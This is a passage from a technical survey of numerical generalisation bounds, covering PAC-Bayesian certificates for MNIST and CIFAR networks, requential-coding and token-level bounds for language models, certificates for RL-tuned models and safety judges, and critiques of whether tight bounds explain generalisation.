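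London reports only this rate, but the constants are explicit. With $M=L=\mu=1$, $n=T=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for uniform picks is 7.8 percentage points. With $\mu=0.1$ instead, it is 70 points. The picks must also stay close to uniform for the bound to be useful. A divergence of 10 over the whole run raises the bound from 7.8 points to 15. Drawing every pick from a fixed half of the examples gives a divergence of $T\ln2$, about 35,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous.

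A second theorem needs no bound on $\omega$ and only an average form of data stability, so it can cover non-convex losses, but its bound grows much faster as $\delta$ shrinks. For uniform picks, it bounds the gap by $\sqrt{(2M^2/n+12M\gamma)/\delta}$, where $\gamma$ is now the average stability. With the same $n$ and $\delta$, this is below 1 only if $\gamma$ is less than about 0.004, and the smallest stability bound for non-convex SGD in the earlier table was 0.013.

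London used the theory mainly to design a sampling rule that favours examples the model gets wrong while staying near the uniform distribution. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network fitted its training data faster with this rule, and one version had slightly higher test accuracy early in training. Favouring those examples more strongly sped up fitting further but lowered test accuracy, as one would expect from the divergence term.

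## Numerical guarantees for neural networks and language models

A certificate is a generalisation bound with a numerical value for one trained predictor, for example an error rate of at most 16% with 96.5% confidence. We must be able to compute or bound each of its terms from the sample, the algorithm and its output. PAC-Bayesian bounds meet this requirement and have given useful certificates for networks with far more weights than training examples.

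### Minimising the bound by gradient descent

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first nonvacuous bounds for deep networks. Langford and Caruana had applied the same idea in 2001 to networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images using SGD with momentum.

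Their prior is a Gaussian centred at the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data. Centring it at zero instead would add more than 100,000 nats to the divergence for the initial weights alone, at the prior variance where their optimisation starts.

The posterior is a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight. The means start at the trained weights, and gradient descent then adjusts both means and variances to minimise the empirical risk plus McAllester's penalty, with the 0–1 loss replaced by a logistic loss that bounds it from above. The variance grows for weights that hardly affect the loss, which lowers the divergence from the prior. This search does not weaken the guarantee because the theorem holds for all posteriors at once. The prior variance is chosen from a fixed list after training, which adds only about 12 nats.

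The last step is to evaluate the bound. The average error over all networks in the posterior has no formula, so Dziugaite and Roy estimated it from a sample of 150,000 networks. They used a Chernoff bound to allow for the sampling error, which adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, and then solved a version of the Seeger–Maurer inequality for the population risk.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL (nats) | Training error | Test error | Certified error |
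|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous |

The certified error rises by only six points when the network has five times as many weights. McAllester's bound would give about 24.5% in the first row, so solving the sharper inequality at the end lowers the bound by eight points. All the error rates in the table are for the noisy networks. The network trained by SGD in the first row has a test error of 1.8%, but the certificate does not cover it.

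Reaching these error rates on random labels would require a divergence of at least about 18,800 nats for any prior, by the argument used earlier for CIFAR-10. The optimisation ended at more than ten times that. Dziugaite and Roy remark that ideally it would have widened the noise until the training error was near 50% and the divergence near zero.

### Priors trained on part of the data

A prior centred at the initial weights has to cover the whole distance that training moves them. Splitting the sample can shorten this distance. The first part is used to train a network whose weights become the centre of the prior, and the second part is used to evaluate the bound. The posterior may depend on both parts, because the theorem requires only the prior to be independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound.

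Certificates of this kind are much closer to the test error. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), a small convolutional network on ten-class MNIST has a test error of 1% and a certified error of 1.5%. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with up to 15 layers and about 13 million weights reach a test error of 14.6% and a certified error of 18%. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight certificates on six data sets and stresses that learning the prior is important.

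A small calculation illustrates how much a bound can depend on the prior. Suppose that half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are used to train the prior, and that the noisy network's error on the other half is 14.6%. At $\delta=0.05$, the Seeger–Maurer bound is 18% when the posterior's divergence from the prior is only about 95 nats, compared with thousands in the MNIST table. If the posterior were equal to the prior, the bound would be 15.6%, and the second half would serve only as a test set.

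### Short codes for networks

Another kind of certificate uses the code-length bound, which replaces the divergence with the number of bits needed to describe the trained network. The usual way to shorten the description is to compress the network after training, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). The decompression program must be fixed in advance, and the certificate applies to the compressed network.

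*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a standard compression method to give the first non-vacuous bounds for networks and problems of practical size, though they were far from tight. According to the paper, a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size then achieved. A calculation with the Seeger–Maurer inequality confirms this. With 1.28 million training images and a training error of 10%, the bound on the error of a 30 KiB network is about 32%, compared with a test error of 30%. At ten times the size, the bound is 84%.

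*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) found that networks trained on structured data are much more compressible than researchers had thought, and obtained tighter bounds than any before. Tightness alone does not establish the title's claim that such bounds can explain generalisation.

### From documents to tokens

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. Tokens in one document depend on each other, so a bound that assumes independent examples must count documents rather than tokens. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Lotfi and colleagues had obtained non-vacuous document-level bounds, but only by compressing the models so much that it severely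 degraded their performance.

A bound can count tokens instead if it replaces the population risk with the expected loss on redrawn tokens. Each training context stays fixed, and only the next token is redrawn from its true distribution given that context. The expected loss is then averaged over all the training contexts. Given the preceding text, the difference between the loss on the actual token and the expected loss on a redrawn one has mean zero, so concentration inequalities for dependent sequences apply. The bound does not measure how well the model will predict in new contexts, a limitation that Finzi and colleagues acknowledge.

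The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, which can be arbitrarily large. To limit it, Finzi and colleagues mix the model's prediction with a small share of uniform guessing over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. For a model with a code of $k$ bits and $n$ training tokens, let

$$c=\frac{k\ln2+\ln(G/\delta)}{n},$$

where $G$ is the size of a grid used in the proof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the smoothed model's expected loss per token is at most

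$$R_S+c\ln V+(\sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt c.$$

Here $R_S$ is the training loss, before smoothing, of the model that the code describes, and $\sigma$ measures how much that model's loss varies around the value expected under its own predictions. The term with $\sqrt2$ accounts for the smoothing. If we instead use the training loss before quantisation, we must add the increase in loss due to quantisation.

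An older inequality has a main term proportional to $\sqrt c$. With 4 bits per weight, 20 training tokens per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, it gives a penalty of about 3.5 nats, while the new bound gives about 2.1. Twenty tokens per weight is roughly the ratio that minimises loss for a fixed amount of computation.

In an example by Finzi and colleagues with 3 bits per weight, the training loss is about 2 nats and the bound adds 1.8, so the guaranteed loss is at most about 3.8 nats. The guarantee is far from vacuous, since uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to a uniform choice among about 45 tokens, compared with about seven for the training loss.

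They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, quantised to 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. Both the variation in the loss and the damage from quantisation fell as models grew. But if the numbers of bits and tokens per weight are fixed, $c$ stays the same, and the terms $c\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2c}$ add about 2 nats at every size. For the penalty to keep shrinking, the length of the code must grow more slowly than the number of weights.

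Finzi and colleagues had evidence that this is possible. They estimated the information in a model from the area between its training-loss curve and its final loss, and found that it grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. But the estimate does not come with a code for reconstructing the model, so it does not give a certificate.

### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, provide such a code. Instead of describing the final weights, they describe a training run that produces them. An encoder and a decoder agree on an initial model (the student), a training rule and a random seed, and then repeat these steps:

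1. The student, whose current distribution is $P_t$, generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. Because the random seed is shared, the encoder and the decoder can both produce this list.
2. A teacher model with distribution $Q_t$, which only the encoder has, accepts one candidate. The acceptance rule gives the accepted batch the same distribution as a batch written by the teacher.
3. The encoder records the candidate's number.
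4. Both sides train the student on the accepted batch and move on to the next step.

The teacher learns from real text, but the code contains neither that text nor the teacher. In bits, the average length of one message is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)+2\log_2\!\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)\big)+5.21.$$

For large batches, the code for the whole run is therefore about as long as the sum of the divergences between teacher and student.

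For example, suppose that the student assigns a coin toss a 50% probability of heads and the teacher assigns it 75%. If the teacher accepts every head and a third of the tails that the student proposes, three quarters of the accepted tosses are heads. An ordinary code based on the student's probabilities needs 1,000 bits for 1,000 of the teacher's tosses. The divergence is 0.19 bits per toss, so a requential code that sends all 1,000 tosses as one batch needs about 209 bits on average. If the student and the teacher assigned the same probabilities, the teacher would always accept the first candidate, and the message would take a single bit.

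An older method, prequential coding, also describes a training run, but it stores the exact training text. At a loss of 3 nats per token and 20 tokens per weight, the text takes about 87 bits per weight, more than the weights themselves take at full precision.

The teacher should be better than the student but close to it. Qiu and colleagues give both models the same architecture and smooth the teacher by averaging its weights over recent steps. Occasionally they also reset the teacher to the student's weights and train it on real text until it returns to its earlier loss. The new teacher is usually closer to the student, and the code does not grow during retraining because the student is paused.

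Nobody needs to run the encoder, which would be impractical because the number of candidates it must search grows exponentially with the divergence. Even the coin example would require about $2^{189}$ of them. A student that trains on batches drawn directly from the teacher has the same distribution as one that goes through the encoder. Qiu and colleagues therefore train this way and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They report a bound on the average length of the code rather than the length of an actual file. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate that the actual length would exceed it by less than 1% with 99% probability.

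At 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about one bit per weight. The table gives the penalty in the per-token bound for different code lengths, with 50,000 possible tokens and $\sigma=0.27$, the level that the Pythia models approach as they grow.

| Bits per weight | $c\ln V$ | Other terms | Total penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 13.8 (vacuous) |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
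| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The number of bits per weight also falls roughly as a power law as models grow, so the certified gap shrinks with scale. On a data set whose tokens are drawn from 96 characters, the gap is 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million weights, which corresponds to at most about half a bit per weight. These bounds are tighter than those for an idealised 4-bit quantisation that does not degrade the model. If the power law continues, the certified gap will tend to zero.

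Unlike the code length of a quantised network, this code length depends on the training run. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass, after which the code grew faster than the training loss fell. The stability bounds for SGD also grow with the length of training, but their growth follows from worst-case constants, while the growth in this bound comes from measured differences between two models.

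The certificate covers the student with smoothed predictions, not the teacher. Certifying an existing language model this way would require distilling it into a student, and the student's guarantee would not apply to the original model.

### Other certifiable surrogates

Nearly all the certificates so far apply to a noisy, compressed or distilled surrogate for the network that someone wanted to use. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) extends a certificate from a surrogate to a chosen model. It certifies a distribution over quantised models, then uses fresh examples to bound the average difference in loss between these models and the chosen one. If 10,000 fresh examples show no difference, this step adds only 0.03 percentage points to the bound, at 95% confidence and for losses between 0 and 1. But one could also use fresh examples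 to test the chosen model directly.

One way to tighten PAC-Bayesian bounds is to add up the prior probabilities of all models that have the same loss on every input. Suppose a uniform prior covers three models, two of which behave identically. Specifying one of the two takes $\ln 3$ nats, while specifying their shared behaviour takes $\ln(3/2)$ nats, which is one bit less. This approach has reportedly given non-vacuous bounds for complete language models that are tighter than bounds based on lossless compression of the weights.

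### Certificates for reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a language model allows much shorter codes than pre-training one from scratch, because the code has to describe only the change in the weights rather than all of them, provided that the original model did not depend on the examples in the bound.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models that learn by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples its answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the trained weights. To separate the randomness from the weights, they add random numbers from a fixed distribution to the model's score for each token and choose the token with the highest total. With the right distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. Each answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the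 random numbers and the weights, so the code-length argument applies.

They first train a teacher by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The teacher then guides a student, which starts from the same model and learns only 3,984 numbers. Rounding these to five levels gives a code of 3,426 to 7,987 bits. For $n$ prompts, $r$ sampled answers per prompt and a code of $k$ bits, the bound subtracts

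$$\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt r}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+2\ln k+\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n_0}}$$

from the student's observed accuracy. The last term appears because they measured the accuracy on only $n_0=4{,}096$ of the prompts, with $r=64$ answers each. At $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives these penalties:

| Task | Training prompts | Code length (bits) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
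| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The certified accuracy is 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy, so the guarantee establishes an improvement on each task for new prompts from the same distribution. The student retains 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training an equally small student directly by reinforcement learning lowers the bound by 15% on average.

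For database queries, Zhu and colleagues also certify an average reward of at least 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1. The measured values were 0.04 for the original model and 0.64 for the student. The bound of 0.56 appears to leave out the last term of the formula, and including it would lower the bound to about 0.52.

### Certificates for language-model judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judges, which are models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In their most compact method, each layer learns between one and four numbers, and all layers share one scale for rounding. For a judge with 32 layers, one number per layer and 2 bits per number, the fine-tuning change takes 80 bits, plus a small overhead. Using a separate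 scale for each layer would increase the 80 bits to 576 bits.

The table gives the range over the five judges, at 95% confidence.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

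On BeaverTails, the certified error is within two points of the test error. However, the compact method is somewhat less accurate than LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that learns many more parameters. LoRA has a test error of about 14% on BeaverTails and 9–11% on Egida, but its certificates are vacuous on all four benchmarks.

Lamb and colleagues argue that their certificates are useful when labelled data are scarce, because no examples need to be held back. But on Egida, a small test set would probably give a tighter guarantee. If a judge is wrong on 17% of 158 held-back examples, a fifth of the data, the Chernoff bound certifies an error of at most 25%. The test-set bound also works for LoRA, where an observed error of 11% would give a certified error of at most 18%. However, holding back these examples leaves only 634 for training.

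### What uniform stability gives for the same networks

A stability bound would apply to the network that ordinary training returns, without added noise, compression or distillation. But it needs a proven limit on $\gamma$, and the known limits are too large. For example, Dziugaite and Roy trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 600 units. SGD made 20 passes over 55,000 images in batches of 100, which is 11,000 steps. Each step had size 0.01, so the step sizes sum to 110. Under the non-convex analysis, even without momentum, an early difference between two runs can grow by a factor of $e^{110\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness constant. This is about $10^{48}$ at $\beta=1$. With $L=1$, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.07 for the bound on $\gamma$ to be less than 1.

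These networks have no finite $\beta$, because their activation function $\max(0,a)$ has a corner. No finite $L$ covers all possible weights either. In a chain of ten linear layers with one weight each, the output is the product of the weights times the input. If every weight is 2 and the input is 1, the gradient of the output has length $2^9\sqrt{10}$, or about 1,600. The stability bounds contain $L^2$, which would be at least 2.6 million, and larger weights would increase it further. A PAC-Bayesian certificate uses only the posterior that training found, so it need not allow for weights that the network never reaches.

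If we assume $L=\beta=1$ anyway and use the step sizes $1/t$ that suit the theory, the bound on $\gamma$ is 0.054 for 20 passes on single examples. This limits the average gap to 5.4 points for a loss between 0 and 1. That average bound is smaller than the PAC-Bayesian certificate, but at the same 96.5% confidence the mean-square argument gives a gap of 68 points, compared with about 13 for the noisy network. Reducing the 68 points to 13 would require $\gamma$ to be about 0.01. The constants are also assumed, not measured, and training with such short steps might not fit the data.

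Because $\gamma$ is a worst case over samples, it must also cover samples with random labels. The same network fitted random labels after 120 passes, with a gap of about 50 points. If that gap is typical, $\gamma$ is at least 0.5 for 120 passes. For the 20 passes with true labels, a bound proportional to the number of steps would then be at least 8 points, and one that grows like the square root of the number of steps would be at least 20. So random labels alone do not rule out a useful stability bound for this network, but the constants above do not give one. The problem is more basic for the judges, which are deterministic and have certificates for the 0–1 loss, so $\gamma=1$ for any judge that depends on its training data.

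Some numerical bounds for networks use a form of stability, but they require added noise during training. Examples include the bounds of Lampert and colleagues for private priors and those of Li and colleagues for noisy gradient descent.

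## Whether a small bound explains generalisation

A certificate can be correct without telling us why a network generalises. It helps to separate three demands on a generalisation bound:

- **Validity.** The number is a true upper limit, and low enough to be useful.
- **Correct movement.** The bound rises with random labels, falls with more data, and stays where it is if a change in training leaves the predictions alone.
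- **A reason in advance.** Before training, there is some ground for expecting a low value on this kind of data.

A test-set bound meets the first two conditions but fails the last, because its value is unknown until it is measured. The VC bound provides a reason in advance, but its value is the same for true and random labels.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes how theorists usually try to meet all three. They run SGD, look for a property that its solutions share, such as small weights, and prove that any network with this property has a small generalisation gap. On this account, trained networks generalise because SGD happens to find ones with this property on real data.

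### What the prior must already favour

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable value of a PAC-Bayesian bound depends only on how empirical risk is distributed under the prior. For Catoni's bound, this follows from the formula for the Gibbs posterior, in which the predictors appear only through the average $\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{-\lambda R_S(w)}$. If one predictor in a million has an empirical risk of 2% and all the others have 50%, the best bound is the same whether the predictors are neural networks or lookup tables, and whether the labels are real or random.

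The proof covers any bound that depends on the posterior only through $R_S(Q)$ and a divergence such as KL. If we redistribute the mass of any posterior $Q$ within each group of predictors with equal empirical risk, so that it is proportional to the prior, $R_S(Q)$ stays the same and the divergence cannot rise. The posterior that minimises the bound therefore weights predictors with equal empirical risk in proportion to the prior. The proof does not cover bounds that also use the variance of the losses.

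So if a bound is lower for true labels than for random ones, the prior must have given more mass to predictors that fit the true labels. How much mass does a good certificate need? For losses between 0 and 1, Catoni's bound reaches a value $G$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{-\lambda R_S(w)}\ge\frac1\delta\,e^{-\lambda G+\lambda^2/8n}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=4nG$, where it equals $e^{-2nG^2}/\delta$. Predictors with empirical risk well above $G$ add almost nothing to the average on the left, so nearly all of it must come from good predictors. By the theorem, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the prior must give mass at least $\alpha e^{-2nG^2}/\delta$ to predictors with empirical risk at most $G/(1-\alpha)$.

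For a certificate of 1.5% from 60,000 examples, with $\delta=0.035$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the prior must put at least $5.3\times10^{-12}$ of its mass on predictors with a training error of at most 1.67% (the paper gives 1.65%). Though small, this mass is far larger than the probability of achieving such an error by guessing each MNIST digit at random, which is below $10^{-50{,}000}$.

In a more generous example, the prior already sorts the images into groups that each contain only one digit, and labels the groups at random. With ten groups and each label used once, the labelling is right with probability $1/10!$, which is high enough. With 20 groups labelled independently, the probability is $10^{-20}$, which is too low.

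The requirement is this strict only because the simple form of Catoni's bound is loose when the training error is near zero. Picard-Weibel and colleagues concede that a tighter bound would weaken the requirement on the prior, and the difference is very large. The table gives the bounds for a posterior restricted to the correct labellings.

| Groups the prior can tell apart | Chance that all labels are right | Catoni, best $\lambda$ | Seeger–Maurer |
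|---|---|---|---|
| 10, each label used once | $2.8\times10^{-7}$ | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| 20 | $10^{-20}$ | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| 100 | $10^{-100}$ | 4.4% | 0.40% |
| 400 | $10^{-400}$ | 8.8% | 1.5% |

With the Seeger–Maurer bound, a mass of about $10^{-390}$ on perfect predictors is enough for a 1.5% certificate. This corresponds to a divergence of 897 nats, or a description of about 1,300 bits. The figure of $10^{-12}$ is therefore specific to one bound, whereas the theorem about the distribution of empirical risk also covers the Seeger–Maurer bound.

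The theorem also helps explain why the divergence in published certificates often does not grow with the size of the network. The priors were trained on part of the data, and larger networks predicted better after that training, so there was less to gain from moving the posterior away from the prior. But this assumes that larger networks predict better, which is part of what we wanted to explain.

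### Certificates compared with plain test sets

When a prior is trained on part of the data, we can ask what the PAC-Bayesian step adds. The examples left over for the bound could instead serve as a test set for the network at the centre of the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues made this comparison for 14 published certificates, using the Chernoff bound at the same 96.5% confidence. The test-set bound was tighter in 13 of them. These are five of the cases, including the exception:

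| Data | Examples left for the bound | PAC-Bayes | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, half the data for the prior | 30,000 | 19.5% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for the prior | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% |

The last two rows show that the improvement comes from giving the prior more data, which lowers the certificate by nearly three points even though fewer examples remain to evaluate it. The noise around the prior's centre is also narrow, which keeps the posterior close to that centre. Such a certificate confirms that ordinary training on the first part of the data produced a good network, but does not explain why.

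This criticism does not apply to priors chosen before any data is seen. The main example is *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, whose prior favours networks with short descriptions. By the theorem on empirical risk, its low bounds imply that, when the labels are real, the prior puts enough mass on compressible networks that fit the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues see this as evidence for the compression heuristic more than for PAC-Bayes.

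Before training, one could have claimed that networks with short descriptions can fit natural images. The same claim fails for random labels. The PAC-Bayesian theorem turns the claim about natural images into a limit on the error, but it does not explain why natural images have this property or why SGD finds networks that compress well.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined how bounds change with the training set size $n$. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using SGD with one example per step, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms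 grew roughly in proportion to $n$.

Two well-known bounds, one of them a PAC-Bayesian margin bound, contain these quantities. Both bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, where $n$ is the training set size. At these rates, a training set 16 times larger cuts the test error to less than a third but makes the bounds more than six times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

A better-placed prior would not obviously help. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained from the same starting point on two independent training sets, and the distance between the resulting weights grew in a similar way. A prior centred at the average output, which works for stable learners, would therefore still be far from most outputs.

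### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

They then asked whether any uniform convergence bound could work, even one restricted to the predictors that training produces on the distribution in question. To define the tightest such bound, they discarded a fraction $\delta$ of all training samples and collected the predictors that the algorithm returns on the rest. The bound is the largest absolute gap between population risk and empirical risk over every pairing of a remaining sample with a collected predictor.

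In their linear example, each input has two parts. The first is $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second part, $x_2$, is Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions with a squared length of about 32. A single pass of gradient steps from zero gives the weights

$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The first part always adds 4 to the margin, because $4n\|u\|^2=4$. On a new example, the noise part adds a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With $n=10{,}000$ and ten million noise dimensions, that standard deviation is about 1, so the error rate is about 0.004%. On a training example, $w_2$ contains that example's own noise, which adds another 32 and brings the margin to about 36.

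If we reverse the noise in every training example, replacing $x_2$ by $-x_2$ and keeping the label, the margins become about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the Gaussian is symmetric. If we may discard at most a quarter of all samples, both a sample and its reversal remain with probability at least one half. The bound has to cover the classifier trained on one and evaluated on the other, where the empirical risk is 100% and the population risk is almost zero. The bound is therefore nearly 100%, even though every classifier in the collection has almost zero population risk.

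Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network. They used SGD to train a network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,000 and 65,000 points from two classes, which lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell like $1/\sqrt n$. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that SGD finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training data. The distortions rarely affect new examples, but they make uniform convergence fail.

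### Which bounds the construction covers

The argument needs a bound that limits the gap in both directions, since the troublesome pairing has an empirical risk far above the population risk. PAC-Bayesian bounds are usually written in one direction. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the two standard ways of transferring them to a single network are nevertheless subject to the problem. One adds the absolute changes in risk when the noise is removed, and the other uses margins. For the first, if the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$, the bound in the linear example is at least

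$$e^{-3/2}(1-\varepsilon)-(1-e^{-3/2})\,\varepsilon,$$

or about 22 percentage points. That is far above the true gap of almost zero, but it is not vacuous, so the result is weaker here than for uniform convergence itself.

The theorem does not cover certificates for noisy, compressed or otherwise modified networks. In the linear example, setting $w_2$ to zero leaves a classifier with so few weights that an ordinary parameter count gives a good bound. But that bound applies to a different classifier, and no such argument can extend it to the original.

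Adding noise to the original weights does not help much either. The margin on new examples is only about 4, so the noise on each weight must have a standard deviation below about 0.7 to keep the noisy classifier accurate on them. Even with a prior of the same standard deviation centred at the average output, the divergence is at least 32 nats per training example, which makes the bound vacuous.

The theorem also does not rule out explanations that use explicit regularisation, truly one-sided bounds, or algorithmic stability, which Nagarajan and Kolter suggest exploring. Stability on average looks promising in their example. With the numbers above, replacing one training example changes the score of a typical new example by about 0.014. The margin is about 4, so the prediction almost never changes. Uniform stability does not give a useful bound, because the prediction for the reversed copy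 of the replaced example does change, so $\gamma=1$.

### Measures that change when the predictions do not

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested how measures computed from trained networks respond to small changes in training. They call a measure fragile if its value or trend changes a lot while the test error barely changes. Some of the measures they tested are proven bounds up to constants, and others are only meant to follow the trend of the error.

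One of their main tests used the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 to 50,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST, and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. The test error curves stayed similar.

| Training | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | starts near $10^5$ and falls steadily |
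| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | near $10^{-1}$, with no consistent direction |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | starts at $10^5$–$10^6$ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted all their training data. It fell gradually under SGD, but under Adam at the same learning rate it rose from about 0.01 to 1. In a test that increased the share of random labels, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the path norm's trend.

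A PAC-Bayesian measure with a prior centred at zero was much steadier under such changes, but it barely depended on the data. Its values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly the same at each sample size, although the test errors differed clearly, and randomising the labels typically had little effect on it.

Even this measure fails when the weights change in length but not in direction. In many networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that suitable changes to the learning rate and weight decay schedules can then multiply the weights at step $t$ by $\alpha^{-t}$, for a suitable $\alpha<1$, without changing the predictions at any step. Without momentum, $\alpha$ can be as low as $1-\eta\mu$. If $\eta\mu=0.00005$, the weights after 100,000 steps can be 148 times as long, and their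 squared length, which appears in the KL divergence for Gaussians, about 22,000 times as large. In the corresponding experiments, the PAC-Bayesian measure grew by orders of magnitude while the test error stayed almost constant.

One objection is that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which predictor training finds. Zhang and Louis agree for changes that alter the predictions. Their strongest evidence comes from the rescaled runs, where the predictions are the same by construction. Their other comparisons show only that the test error was similar, and two networks with the same error can compute different functions.

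A proven bound that is fragile is still true, but we cannot take its high or low value as the cause of good or bad generalisation.

### A PAC-Bayesian bound on functions

Zhang and Louis make an exception for a bound that Louis had helped to develop. It uses the probability $p$ that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. In the notation used here, let the posterior be the prior restricted to the weights that fit. The divergence is then $\ln(1/p)$, and the Seeger–Maurer bound becomes

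$$-\ln\big(1-R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 10,000 examples, each randomly given one of two labels, $p$ averages $2^{-10{,}000}$, which gives a bound of about 50%, as it should. If $p$ rose to $e^{-1{,}000}$ with the true labels, the bound would be 9.6%. All weight settings that compute the same function are counted together, so rescaling the weights of a trained network does not change the bound.

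On two-class versions of the three data sets, the bound was non-vacuous and close to the test error. It ranked the data sets correctly, followed the slopes of their learning curves, and rose steadily with the share of random labels. We can also evaluate it without training a network. Of the measures in the study, it therefore comes closest to explaining generalisation in advance. The explanation is that the architecture favours functions that fit these data, even with random weights.

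Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that deep networks have no natural data-free prior, because the output of a very wide network with random weights becomes insensitive to the input as the number of layers grows without limit. Judging by these results, the random-weight prior still favours useful functions on these simple tasks at the depth of ResNet-50.

Zhang and Louis acknowledge clear limits to the bound. They estimate $p$ with a Gaussian process, which approximates the network as infinitely wide, so the computed values are not strict guarantees. The bound applies to a random function that fits the data, not to the network that SGD returns. It is also the same for every optimiser and learning rate, and it cannot account for the features that a network learns during training. If those features are why a finite network does better than its infinitely wide counterpart, the bound cannot explain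 the difference.

### When a tight bound can exist at all

All the upper bounds so far may be far above the true values. Gastpar and colleagues call a bound tight if, with high probability over samples, it is close to the population risk. They call it uniformly tight if this holds for every algorithm and every distribution. A uniformly tight bound would be a formula for estimating the population risk from the sample and the learned predictor.

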